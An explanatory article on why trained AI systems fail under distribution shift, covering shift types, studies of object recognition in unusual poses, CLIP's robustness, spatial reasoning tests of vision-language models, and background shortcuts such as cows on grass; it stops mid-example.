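# Brittleness of AI under distribution shift: why systems fail on unusual but simple situations

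## What distribution shift is and why an easy case can defeat a trained system

A self-driving car crashed at an overturned double trailer, a big object with its lights in unusual positions. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the computer scientist Phil Koopman, who blamed the crash on training data that had no pictures of a double trailer on its side. Koopman said a person would clearly have seen that something big was in the road.

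Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it encounters in use. The training distribution is the range of situations from which the training data came, together with how often each occurs. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if inputs of its kind are absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. Some loss of accuracy in unfamiliar conditions is unsurprising, since people also do worse in them, but it is puzzling when a system fails where no adult would. A system is brittle when it loses much of its performance after a change that leaves the task easy for people. The problem matters for image classifiers, chatbots, robot arms and driverless cars because they all learn their behaviour from examples.

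### Why a good test score says little about rare cases

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training starts from examples, each consisting of an input x (a photograph, say) and the right answer y. A loss function ℓ scores how bad the model's answer f(x) is, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over all n examples as small as it can:

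average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this quantity the empirical risk. It stands in for something the developer cannot compute, the expected loss over every case that might come up. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines that expected loss, or risk, as

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from a distribution p

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the expected error, or the share of answers that are wrong. A model's error rate is always relative to a particular distribution p, so changing p can change the error rate even if the model's parameters stay the same.

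Developers estimate the expected error using a test set of examples they kept out of training. The estimate is unbiased, and its uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. But a test set from the same source as the training data has the same distribution p, so odd cases are just as rare in it, and the error it estimates is an average.

Suppose a model errs on 1% of common inputs and on 60% of a rare kind that makes up 0.1% of the data. Its overall error is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 60%, or about 1.06%. If it handled the rare kind as well as the common inputs, its error would be 1.00%. With 10,000 test examples, this difference is smaller than the ordinary sampling uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points. Roughly ten of those examples belong to the rare kind, and the model gets about six of them wrong, along with about a hundred others. Someone who already suspected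 the weakness could pick out the rare examples and check them, but the overall score gives no reason to suspect it.

If the rare kind rises to 20% of the system's cases, the error rate becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8%, twelve times the tested figure, even though the model has not changed.

The arithmetic also weakens training. Reducing the error on the rare weakness from 60% to 1% would lower the average by 0.06 points, as would reducing the error on common inputs from 1% to 0.94%. Training that minimises the average error therefore favours neither improvement. Developers can instead minimise the error on the worst-performing group of examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this requires someone to have labelled the groups and cannot protect a group with no examples in the data.

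### What can change between training and use

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the relation between inputs and answers stays fixed. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons. The right answer for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the drawing looks very different from the photographs the program was trained on.

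In label shift, some answers become more or less common, but the cases belonging to each answer typically look the same. During an influenza wave, influenza causes much the same symptoms as before, but a far larger share of patients have it. A diagnostic model that learned how common influenza was last summer will underestimate the chance that a feverish, coughing patient has it.

Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies by region in the United States.

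The overturned trailer is a covariate shift, because tipping over changed how the trailer looked but not the fact that it was an obstacle. Most failures on unusual but simple cases are of this kind, and they look foolish because the rule a person would apply has not changed. The worked example above is a milder kind of shift that Zhao calls subpopulation shift, in which only the proportions of familiar groups change. Zhao also warns that naming a shift proves nothing, and that a method that relies on some part of the distribution staying fixed is only as good as the evidence that it does.

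### Rare in training, or absent from it

If a kind of input is rare in training but present, the developer can apply the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives each training example a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in training. For a rare kind that goes from 0.1% to 20%, the weight is 200, and for the common inputs it is about 0.8. Minimising the weighted average error then amounts to minimising the expected error under the new distribution. However, weighting adds no new examples, so the system may still have only a handful of the rare kind to learn from, and the developer must know or estimate the new proportions.

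If the kind is absent from the training data, the denominator is zero and there is no example to weight. Zhao gives a short proof that no method using the training data alone can get around this. Take a region of inputs that never occurs in training but does occur in use, and imagine two worlds that differ only in that the right answers inside the region are reversed. Both worlds produce identical training data, so any learning method produces the same model in both. Every answer the model gives inside the region is wrong in one of the two worlds, so in at least one of them it is wrong on at least half of the cases there.

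In the trailer example, the second world is one in which cars can safely drive through trailers that lie on their sides. People rule that world out because they know about solid objects, but a system has that knowledge only if it comes from the examples or the system's design. The proof shows only that success can't be guaranteed without further assumptions. Trained models often do well on cases that were not in their training examples, because those cases resemble the examples in ways that matter and the model happens to use those similarities. Someone has to check whether a particular model does so.

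An inequality by Ben-David and collaborators, which Zhao also sets out, shows where the trouble can lie when the task is a yes-or-no classification:

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½d + λ*

In this bound, d measures how much the rate of disagreement between two models of the given type can differ between the old inputs and the new ones, and λ* is the lowest combined error that any single model of that type could reach on both. If people find the new cases easy, one rule evidently works for both sets of inputs, so λ* is small provided the model type can express something like that rule. A large d still permits failure but doesn't make it certain, because the right-hand side is only an upper limit.

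### What counts as simple

"Simple" here means easy for people, as measured by their accuracy, so an input can have many parts and still be simple. For example, an adult can quickly work out how many eggs three trays can hold. This is one of the questions about images in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Su and colleagues included a question only if three annotators, working separately, all answered it correctly and nobody could work out the answer from the text alone. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% of the 2,876 questions correctly at least once in three tries, and 27.5% of the counting questions. Because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, the benchmark concentrates on models' weak spots, and these figures don't show how often the model fails on easy visual questions in general.

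The gap between people and models can be much wider. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested both on 85 visual questions, many of them about counting shapes or regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six leading models got nine questions right, or 10.6%.

Designers can misjudge what people find easy, so human performance needs to be measured. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Its designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that human participants produced the correct grid only 73% of the time, while OpenAI's model o3 reached 77% when it received the grids as text. A model's failure on one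 of these puzzles is therefore weaker evidence of brittleness than a failure on a question that everybody gets right.

### Natural and adversarial inputs

Some unusual inputs arise by accident, such as an overturned trailer in the path of a self-driving car. An adversarial input is one that somebody searched for or designed to make a system fail. Spam is a common example, because senders write new messages that look different from the ones a filter already catches.

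How much a weakness matters depends on whether the inputs occur naturally or come from an adversary. For natural inputs, the frequency of the weakness matters, and a 60% error rate on one input in a thousand may be tolerable in a photo album. An adversary who finds the weakness will send only those inputs, which raises the overall error rate to 60%. A defence against attackers also has to assume something about what an attacker can do, and natural changes need not fit those assumptions, so Zhao treats guarantees against attacks and guarantees against natural shifts separately. For example, a model that withstands tiny malicious changes to an image may still fail on images of a snowstorm.

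Some cases fall in between. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a hypothetical lender whose model finds that people who wear Oxford shoes repay their loans and people who wear sneakers do not. Once the lender acts on this, applicants start wearing Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment. The applicants are only trying to get a loan, but the lender's use of the model has shifted its inputs. Benchmarks such as HumanSightBench are also in between, because the images are ordinary but researchers picked them partly for being hard for models. The images therefore show that a weakness exists but are little help in estimating how often a user will run into it.

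### Three explanations

Why would a system that handles thousands of trailers fail on one lying down? Three answers are in circulation, and they recommend different repairs.

Koopman attributes these failures to having too few training examples of unusual situations. Machine learning relies on many examples, so a system may have no basis for handling a situation it has rarely seen. If this is right, systems should fail more often in rarer situations, and training them on more examples of the situations they fail in should fix the problem.

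Another explanation lies in what the model learned from its training cases. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a roadside detector trained on images from a game engine that drew every roadside with the same texture. The detector did very well on more images from the engine but failed badly in a real car. A prior works similarly. It is an expectation drawn from past data before the model processes the present input, and a strong one can override the evidence. On this account, more data of the same sort will not help. The useful examples are those in which the cue does not predict the right answer.

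The remaining answer is that trained systems lack the abstract concepts people use to handle new situations. Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has argued a version of this since the 1990s. He trained small neural networks on very simple problems and found that they coped with modest departures from their training examples but went systematically wrong far from them. He attributes this to "localism", meaning that what such networks learn is tied to cases near the training examples. His favourite contrast is with how people use the English past tense. A speaker who has never met the invented verb "to outgorbachev" can still say "outgorbacheved", because the rule "add -ed" applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like. He argues that a driver needs a similarly general rule against running into big things, whichever way up they are. He thinks neural networks have no good way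 to learn such rules and should be combined with symbolic systems that state rules explicitly, as a calculator does.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasizes concepts and analogy more than explicit rules. Her survey of the field, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), says that people make sense of a new situation mainly by likening it to earlier ones. In Communications of the ACM, she gives the example of a bridge, a concept people extend well beyond structures over water. In a seminar abstract, she says it "can be argued" that the lack of humanlike concepts causes both brittleness and vulnerability to adversarial attack, a more cautious claim than Marcus's. She was blunter about whether enough data would eventually produce abstraction, telling Quanta Magazine in *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*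 (2021) that she did not think it would.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, have since challenged that doubt by overtaking people on ARC, the harder set of grid puzzles on which ConceptARC builds. Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, therefore asked models to state the rule they had found as well as the final grid. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour code, and deleting the first two. The codes were arbitrary digits that stood for colours in the text version. The rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. Across the benchmark, the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

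This is good evidence that a high score can rest on the wrong idea, but it does not clearly favour the third explanation over the second, since a rule about colour codes is a typical shortcut. The same experiments also show that a model can have the right concept and fail to apply it. When the models received the puzzles as images, their accuracy collapsed, yet a substantial share of their rules were the intended ones.

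Newer work with the same kind of puzzle also gives mixed results. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and examined models' internal representations as the models worked on them. The representations grouped puzzles by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, even when the rules and scenes differed considerably. This is a form of abstraction, and is hard to reconcile with the claim that neural networks cannot acquire any. But the grouping followed operations much more than the higher-level concepts the puzzles are about, such as inside and outside. The best model got 63% of individual grids right, but all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of puzzles. If its errors were random, it would have solved about 1% of puzzles, so it evidently had a working rule for some puzzles and, for many others,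 a rule that worked only part of the time. The study tested only models with openly available weights, so it may understate what the strongest systems can do.

### The reply from scale

Many AI developers accept that the failures are real but deny that they reveal a missing ingredient. They argue that broader data makes unfamiliar cases familiar, that larger models learn more general patterns from that data, and that the gap keeps shrinking. The strong form of this view is the scaling hypothesis, which holds that more data and more computing chips would be enough to reach general intelligence. Marcus (2025) describes and rejects it in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. The blogger shash42 takes a more modest position in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, observing that language models now cope with completely novel phrasings and misspellings, and that developers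 can create data for any kind of task they can describe.

Newer models do better on easy questions, but they are still inconsistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a benchmark of 544 easy prompts from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026. By November, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. This slightly overstates the gain, because the original five included a small, cheap model, and the strongest models may never have had trouble with some of the questions. The five best models averaged only 85.8% on a stricter measure, which required consistent success across repeated tries and sets of four related prompts. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, similarly found that reasoning models had clearly improved on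 simple problems, but their results still varied widely between versions of a problem that differed in neither structure nor difficulty.

Some people who build these systems also have doubts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict text learns a model of the world. Two years later he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental, as Mitchell reports in *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review.

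The dispute is harder to settle than either side's examples suggest, partly because the explanations overlap. A shortcut survives only while the data lack the cases that would expose it, so a believer in coverage can count every shortcut as a gap in the data. A believer in scale can add that a model acquires concepts once the coverage is wide enough. Progress on known failures doesn't settle the dispute either, because developers can collect data for any failure that somebody has described, so everyone should expect that gap to shrink. The overturned trailer was a problem because nobody had described that failure beforehand. Su and colleagues note that a low score on their benchmark establishes that a gap exists, but finding out whether more data would close it takes a training experiment with the test questions held back.

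## Familiar objects in unusual poses

A school bus lying on its roof is still easy to recognise. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) measured how often an image classifier could recognise everyday objects in such poses. An image classifier takes a picture and divides its confidence among a fixed list of labels. The one tested most, Google's Inception-v3, had learned 1,000 labels from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its first choice is right for 77% of ImageNet's test photographs.

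### Thirty objects in random positions

Photographs of overturned buses are scarce, so Alcorn and colleagues made their own pictures. They bought about 100 three-dimensional computer models and kept the 30 best, 20 of vehicles and 10 of other things found on streets, such as a traffic light. Each matched one ImageNet label. A renderer, the kind of program that draws video game scenes, turned each model into a flat picture. Six numbers set the object's pose, three for its position (left or right, up or down, near or far) and three for its yaw (turning on the spot), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping onto one side). The background was a single colour, because classifiers can sometimes guess a label from the surroundings alone.

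To check that the pictures were realistic enough, Alcorn and colleagues first rendered each object upright, from 12 directions and at three distances. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these ordinary views correctly, better than it does on real photographs, so the artificial look of the objects can't explain the failures that followed.

The program then searched at random, repeatedly drawing a value for each of the six numbers, rendering the picture and recording the network's label. It did this under bright, medium and dim light. For the median object, the network was right 3.09% of the time, and accuracy was low in every light. The wrong labels included 990 of the 1,000 on the list. The network made many errors with high confidence, such as labelling one render a fireboat with a confidence of 0.98, but its typical confidence was lower for wrong answers (0.21) than for right ones (0.41). It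 recognised the front of a school bus extremely well but failed on a real photograph of one that had flipped over.

Alcorn and colleagues also took poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time. Changing the pitch by about 8°, the roll by 9°, the yaw by 10° or the sideways position by two pixels was typically enough to cause an error. The starting poses were random ones that the network happened to recognise, and many may already have been borderline. So the result doesn't mean that an 8° tilt makes an ordinary view of a bus unrecognisable.

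Other networks failed on the same pictures. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues picked 1,350 renders that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9, and tried them on two more ImageNet classifiers. AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different photo collection, got 75.5% wrong. The networks mostly share a general weakness on unusual poses rather than specific blind spots, since AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses wrong, and only 10.1% of its errors matched the label that Inception-v3 had given.

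Training on difficult poses helped AlexNet mainly with the objects it had trained on. After AlexNet trained on ImageNet plus misclassified renders of the 30 objects, its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. Its error on seven other objects from the same categories, which it had not trained on, fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The test was harsh because the extra training included only one object per category, and Alcorn and colleagues accept that many more objects might help.

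### How much the 3% figure means

The 3.09% comes from a distribution in which every pose is equally likely, but buses on real roads are nearly always upright. The search also placed objects up to 28 units from the camera, compared with 4 to 8 units in the ordinary views, so most of the random pictures show an object smaller than it ever was in the ordinary views. The network's correct answers were concentrated among the closer objects. People would probably fail to recognize the object in some of the pictures too, but Alcorn and colleagues did not measure how many.

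So the figure doesn't measure how often a driverless car would fail, but the objection has limits. After the extra training, AlexNet correctly identified about 93% of random poses of the objects it had trained on, so most of those pictures must have contained enough detail to identify the object. The misclassified photographs from the internet also show that some of the difficult poses do occur.

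### What photographs leave out

People photograph things the way they usually see them, so most photos of a bus show it upright, from the front or the side, filling the frame. ImageNet covers only a small share of the directions from which a camera could view a bus, and Alcorn and colleagues found supporting evidence when they searched it for the nearest matches to their renders. When a bus rolls over, its underside shows and its windows may be hidden. The label is unchanged, so this is a covariate shift, but few of the features the network relied on are still visible.

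Ordinary training does not require a network to learn more than how objects look from particular angles, because the loss function depends only on whether the label is right. A network that associates "school bus" with a collection of typical appearances can score as well on the training photographs as one that has learned the bus's three-dimensional shape and can work out how it looks from below. Their performance differs only on poses missing from those photographs.

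Ball-like objects help test this explanation. A ball looks much the same from every side, so a network that has learned its usual appearance has learned nearly all of its appearances. Alcorn and colleagues found that Inception-v3 was far more accurate across the range of poses for such objects than for the vehicles and street furniture, where its correct answers clustered around certain rotations.

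Developers can easily add some missing views by turning photographs on their sides and training on the results. But this only rotates the whole scene within the plane of the picture, so it can't reveal the underside of a bus photographed from the front. That view requires another photograph or a three-dimensional model.

### ObjectNet

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. A program randomly picked the room, the object's rotation and the camera angle. A phone app showed an animated box turning into the required position, and the worker lined up the object with it. Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, of which 50,000 passed the checks. Those 50,000 cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also have ImageNet labels.

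On those 113 categories, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same categories in ImageNet. MIT CSAIL's *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models* reports that accuracy fell from as high as 97% to 50–55%. People were about 95% accurate in a preliminary test with seven annotators. The images show real objects in real rooms, close to the camera and mostly unobstructed, so the objection about tiny, distant renders does not apply.

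The randomisation also let Barbu and colleagues look at each factor separately. Accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for camera angle and room. These gaps are probably too large, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions from best to worst within each category before averaging across categories. With only about 160 photographs per category, some conditions would rank higher by chance. This makes it hard to say how much of the total loss comes from rotation alone.

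*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that part of the drop on ObjectNet could come from classifiers naming a different object from the labelled one, because many of its scenes contain several objects and ImageNet classifiers learned from pictures of single objects. An earlier reanalysis by Ali Borji identified possible labelling problems but still found a substantial drop after allowing for them.

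Extra examples helped less with ObjectNet than with other datasets. On 11 other datasets, retraining a network on eight pictures per category had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. On the shared ObjectNet categories, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-152 from 29% to 39%, and using 64 pictures per category raised it only to 50%. Barbu and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, so these results show that its existing visual features were poorly suited to the new poses. Retraining the whole network might have helped more.

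### Effective robustness

ObjectNet scores rose over the years along with ImageNet scores, which raises a problem of measurement. A new model may do better on odd poses because it copes with them better, or merely because it is a better classifier all round. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two. They plotted the accuracy of 78 standard models on ordinary ImageNet photographs against their accuracy on a shifted test set such as ObjectNet. After a rescaling of the axes, the points fell close to a straight line, so a standard model's ordinary accuracy predicts its shifted accuracy well. Effective robustness, ρ, is the amount by which a model f beats the prediction:

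ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Suppose the line predicts 40% on ObjectNet for a model that gets 80% on ordinary photographs. If the model actually gets 50% on ObjectNet, its effective robustness is 10 points. If another model also gets 50% on ObjectNet, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs is high enough that the line predicts 50%, its effective robustness is zero.

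By this measure, the field had made very little progress. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 that used methods meant to increase robustness. Most of these methods gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. But the best models trained this way beat the prediction by only a point or two, and one trained on 300 million images fell slightly below it.

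### Where CLIP's gains come from

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which rose much further above the line. CLIP learned by matching 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each label and choosing the best match, so it needs no training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the model closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts.

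CLIP's better results could reflect better generalisation or broader training data. If its 400 million training pictures from the web include many chairs on their sides, such a chair is no longer out-of-distribution for CLIP. CLIP's developers favoured the second explanation, citing its performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. CLIP read only 88% of the digits correctly, worse than a simple statistical method applied directly to the pixels, and a search found almost no similar pictures in its training data. They concluded that CLIP does little about brittle generalisation and instead relies on the hope that "all data will be effectively in-distribution", an assumption they called naive.

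CLIP had not simply memorised the test pictures. Its developers searched the training data for copies of images from 35 test sets and found that overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. ObjectNet's photographs could not have been in the training data, because they appeared after OpenAI had assembled it. But training pictures can help without being copies, and a photograph of a different upturned chair may be enough to help CLIP recognise one in ObjectNet.

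Later experiments narrowed down the cause. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that changing the size of a training set without changing its distribution leaves effective robustness unchanged. A larger set improves ordinary accuracy, but the extra robustness comes from the kinds of pictures in the set. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs are not robust, whereas those trained on broader web collections are, so the captions and the matching method are unlikely to be the cause.

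Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the coverage explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* CLIP recognised 69% of test sketches that had duplicates in its training data but 35% of those with no close counterpart, so similarity clearly mattered. For each test picture, they then removed every picture from CLIP's web training data that resembled it more than the closest ImageNet training picture did, and trained a new model on the rest. If close matches explained CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models, the new model's accuracy should have fallen towards theirs. It dropped on some tests but stayed high overall.

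This rules out the simplest version of the coverage explanation, in which CLIP succeeds because it has seen near-copies of the test images. A broader version remains possible, because removing the closest matches to a set of test photographs still leaves millions of pictures of other things from odd angles, from which a model may learn how objects in general look when tipped over. Whether to call that generalisation or coverage is partly a matter of definition, but the role of variety in the data matters in practice. If variety is the cause, the benefit should run out where the variety does, as it did with MNIST. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP was not robust to artificial image changes or adversarial attacks, and suggested that data overlap accounts for at least part of its robustness to natural shifts.

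### A fairer test of rotation

Four years after the school bus experiment, Abbas and Deny (2022) repeated it with 38 newer networks under easier conditions in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*. They used 17 objects, and a standard network recognised each one at least 90% of the time when the object was within 10° of upright. In the main test they rotated an object about one axis at a time and kept its size fixed, so no object became tiny.

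The failure was much smaller than in 2018 but persisted. Accuracy averaged 29.5 points lower on rotated views than on upright ones. The best network, a version of Google's EfficientNet trained on 300 million images with a method called Noisy Student, lost 14.5 points, and the worst lost 45.5. The type of network and the training objective made little difference. Very large training sets helped a great deal, but a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images did no better than the EfficientNet. CLIP's large training set did not help it on these rendered objects, perhaps because nobody had tuned it to ImageNet's labels.

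Every network did worst at about 90°, when an object points towards the camera or away from it and shows the least of its usual outline. The EfficientNet, whose training had included tilted pictures, did very well when Abbas and Deny rotated the entire image. It did worse when they rotated only the object, and worst when the rotation brought a new side into view. This fits the argument that rotating a flat image can't supply views missing from the training data.

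The model mistook a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark in poses that hid the head, which is forgivable because a person would do the same. It also made errors that were not forgivable, confusing a tank at 90° with a shield and a cannon with a harp.

A further test helps explain why the 2018 figures were so extreme. When Abbas and Deny both rotated objects about all three axes and resized them, the loss grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, they could predict the accuracy under both changes by multiplying the accuracy under rotation alone by the accuracy under resizing alone. A network that gets 80% right under either change would get about 64% right under both. The effects of unusual conditions therefore compound, and Alcorn and colleagues had varied rotation, distance and position at once.

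Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on videos filmed by people walking around ordinary objects. The networks scored only 5.2 points lower on average than on a standard photo test, and four that had trained on very large datasets, including two versions of CLIP, lost almost nothing. Someone who walks around a chair sees its back and sides but seldom its underside. The problem was close to solved by 2022 for upright objects seen from this range of views.

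### People and the time they need

None of these rotation experiments had given people and machines the same test. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) did so in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, using 51 upright and 96 rotated pictures of 51 objects. Each question offered the correct label and one wrong label, so guessing would score 50%.

With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated pictures, about the same as for upright ones. Five networks built purely for image recognition averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, varied enormously:

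| Observer | Correct on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% |

The test was somewhat unfair to machines. Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because the EfficientNet got them wrong, and different networks tend to fail on the same pictures. But people also did better on the rest, scoring nearly 100% while the best of the five image networks scored 82%.

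People lost their advantage in another part of the experiment, where the picture appeared for only 40 milliseconds before a flickering checkerboard replaced it to interrupt further processing. Their accuracy on upright objects was still 90.2%, but on rotated ones it fell to 69.8%, about the level of the image networks. With 150 milliseconds, accuracy on rotated objects recovered to 88.4%. With no time limit, people took two seconds on average to answer.

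This suggests that the brain does extra work to recognize an object from an unusual view. Ollikka and colleagues discuss several possibilities for what that work is. The brain may be collecting more evidence from a noisy signal. Later visual areas may also send signals back to earlier ones, which helps to group features and fill in hidden parts. Slower exchanges with other brain regions, including those that direct the eyes from one part of the object to another, may contribute too, but they seem to start too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. An ordinary image network does none of this, because it passes every picture through the same fixed sequence of layers once.

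Hurried people and these networks make different mistakes. All five networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matches, while most people recognized it even when they saw it for only 40 milliseconds. Hurried people struggled with a jellyfish, which has the outline of a lampshade, while the networks identified it from its surface pattern. People seem to rely more on overall structure, and the networks more on details.

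Gemini's result is also some evidence against the idea that a machine needs extra time. Gemini matched people even though the instructions asked for an answer of one or two words, which left no room for written reasoning. It may be able to check each proposed label against the picture, as people can, or it may have been trained on more varied views. Either way, current methods can produce a model that recognises rotated objects about as well as people do, at least with synthetic pictures and two labels to choose from, and the best models had largely overcome this part of the problem by 2024.

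### Recognising a rotated object and reasoning about rotation

A model trained on enough views of chairs can recognise an upturned one by matching the picture with the word, even if it cannot work out how a chair's appearance changes as it turns. In tests from 2026, vision-language models did far worse at reasoning about the rotation itself.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and several open ones such as Qwen3-VL-8B, on photographs of 73 products on a turntable. Each model saw two views of a product and had to say whether it had turned and, if so, how far. GPT-5.4 was right about whether the product had turned in 97.9% of cases. When it had to say whether the turn was small (under 60°), medium or large (over 120°), it was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. The average model scored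 40.5%.

When asked for exact angles, three open models answered 0°, 90° or 180° between 91.8% and 100% of the time, although the true angles also included 30°, 45°, 60°, 120°, 135° and 150°. They answered in much the same way when given no pictures. Their answers seem to reflect a prior about which angles are common in text. People also found exact angles hard and got 56.5% right, but their errors were near misses, such as answering 45° for 30°.

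Predicting the result of a rotation is even harder for small models. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used strings of characters that turn into other readable strings when upside down, as 66 turns into 99. Six of the nine open models they tested read more than 90% of the strings correctly in either orientation. When the models saw only the original and had to predict how it would read upside down, the best of them, MiniCPM-V-4.5, was correct 6.14% of the time. The models also did poorly when given the string as typed text, so the fault is not only in how they process images.

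Moving the camera instead of the object causes similar errors. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapted a clinical test of spatial memory in which the participant studies a computer-generated landscape, then picks it out of four landscapes shown in new colours and lighting. GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time when the viewpoint stayed the same. When the viewpoint moved by 45° or more, it was right on 31% of trials and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 39%, compared with 82% for a human observer and 25% for guessing.

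These models do have some sense of layout, though it is coarse. Frey made the wrong landscapes differ more from the right one, so that landmarks in the closest alternative were an average of 31 metres out of place instead of about 7. Gemini's score then rose to 85% and GPT-5.6 Luna's to 55%. The open models did not benefit from this change, and making them bigger didn't help with new viewpoints either. Between the 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy from the same viewpoint rose from 30% to 75%, but accuracy from a new one fell from 29% to 20%.

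People need extra time to recognize objects from unusual views, but the evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models do so. In Frey's test, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen model scored 19% from new viewpoints, the same as the ordinary version. *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found a clear benefit on questions about robots filmed by several cameras. GPT-5 scored 56.4%, compared with 30.9% for GPT-4.1, the best non-reasoning model, and 91.0% for people. GPT-5 did well at tracking where objects stood relative to each other (82.4%) but poorly at finding the same object in two camera views (29.0%). Writing out steps seems to help more with working through a layout the model has already grasped than with matching one view to another.

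None of the four tests included GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation, which may do better. There is also evidence that models encode more about rotation than they use. In the turntable study, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal values of three open models. It judged whether a turn was small, medium or large considerably more accurately than the models did in their own answers. When each model was given such decoded estimates as text, its average score across all eight tasks rose by between 7.9 and 12.6 points. Even so, Qwen3-VL-8B, the best open model without the estimates, stayed below 60%, while people averaged 81.8%.

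## Animals and X-rays in unfamiliar surroundings

A cow on a beach looks like any other cow except for its surroundings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives examples from ClarifAI, a commercial service that labels photographs. Its labels for cows in an alpine pasture included "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another the closest label to "cow" was "mammal". Three chosen photographs can't show how common such failures are, but they suggest a cause. Most photographs of cows contain grass, so a system can use grass as a shortcut for recognising cows.

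Suppose a training set of photographs has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right for 95% of these photographs, although it uses no information about the animals. Now suppose that in a new set of photographs, 95% of the cows are on sand and 95% of the camels are on grass. The rule is right for only 5% of these, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

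Compare this with a rule based on the animal's shape that is right 90% of the time in either setting:

| Rule | Accuracy in the usual settings | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 5% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% |

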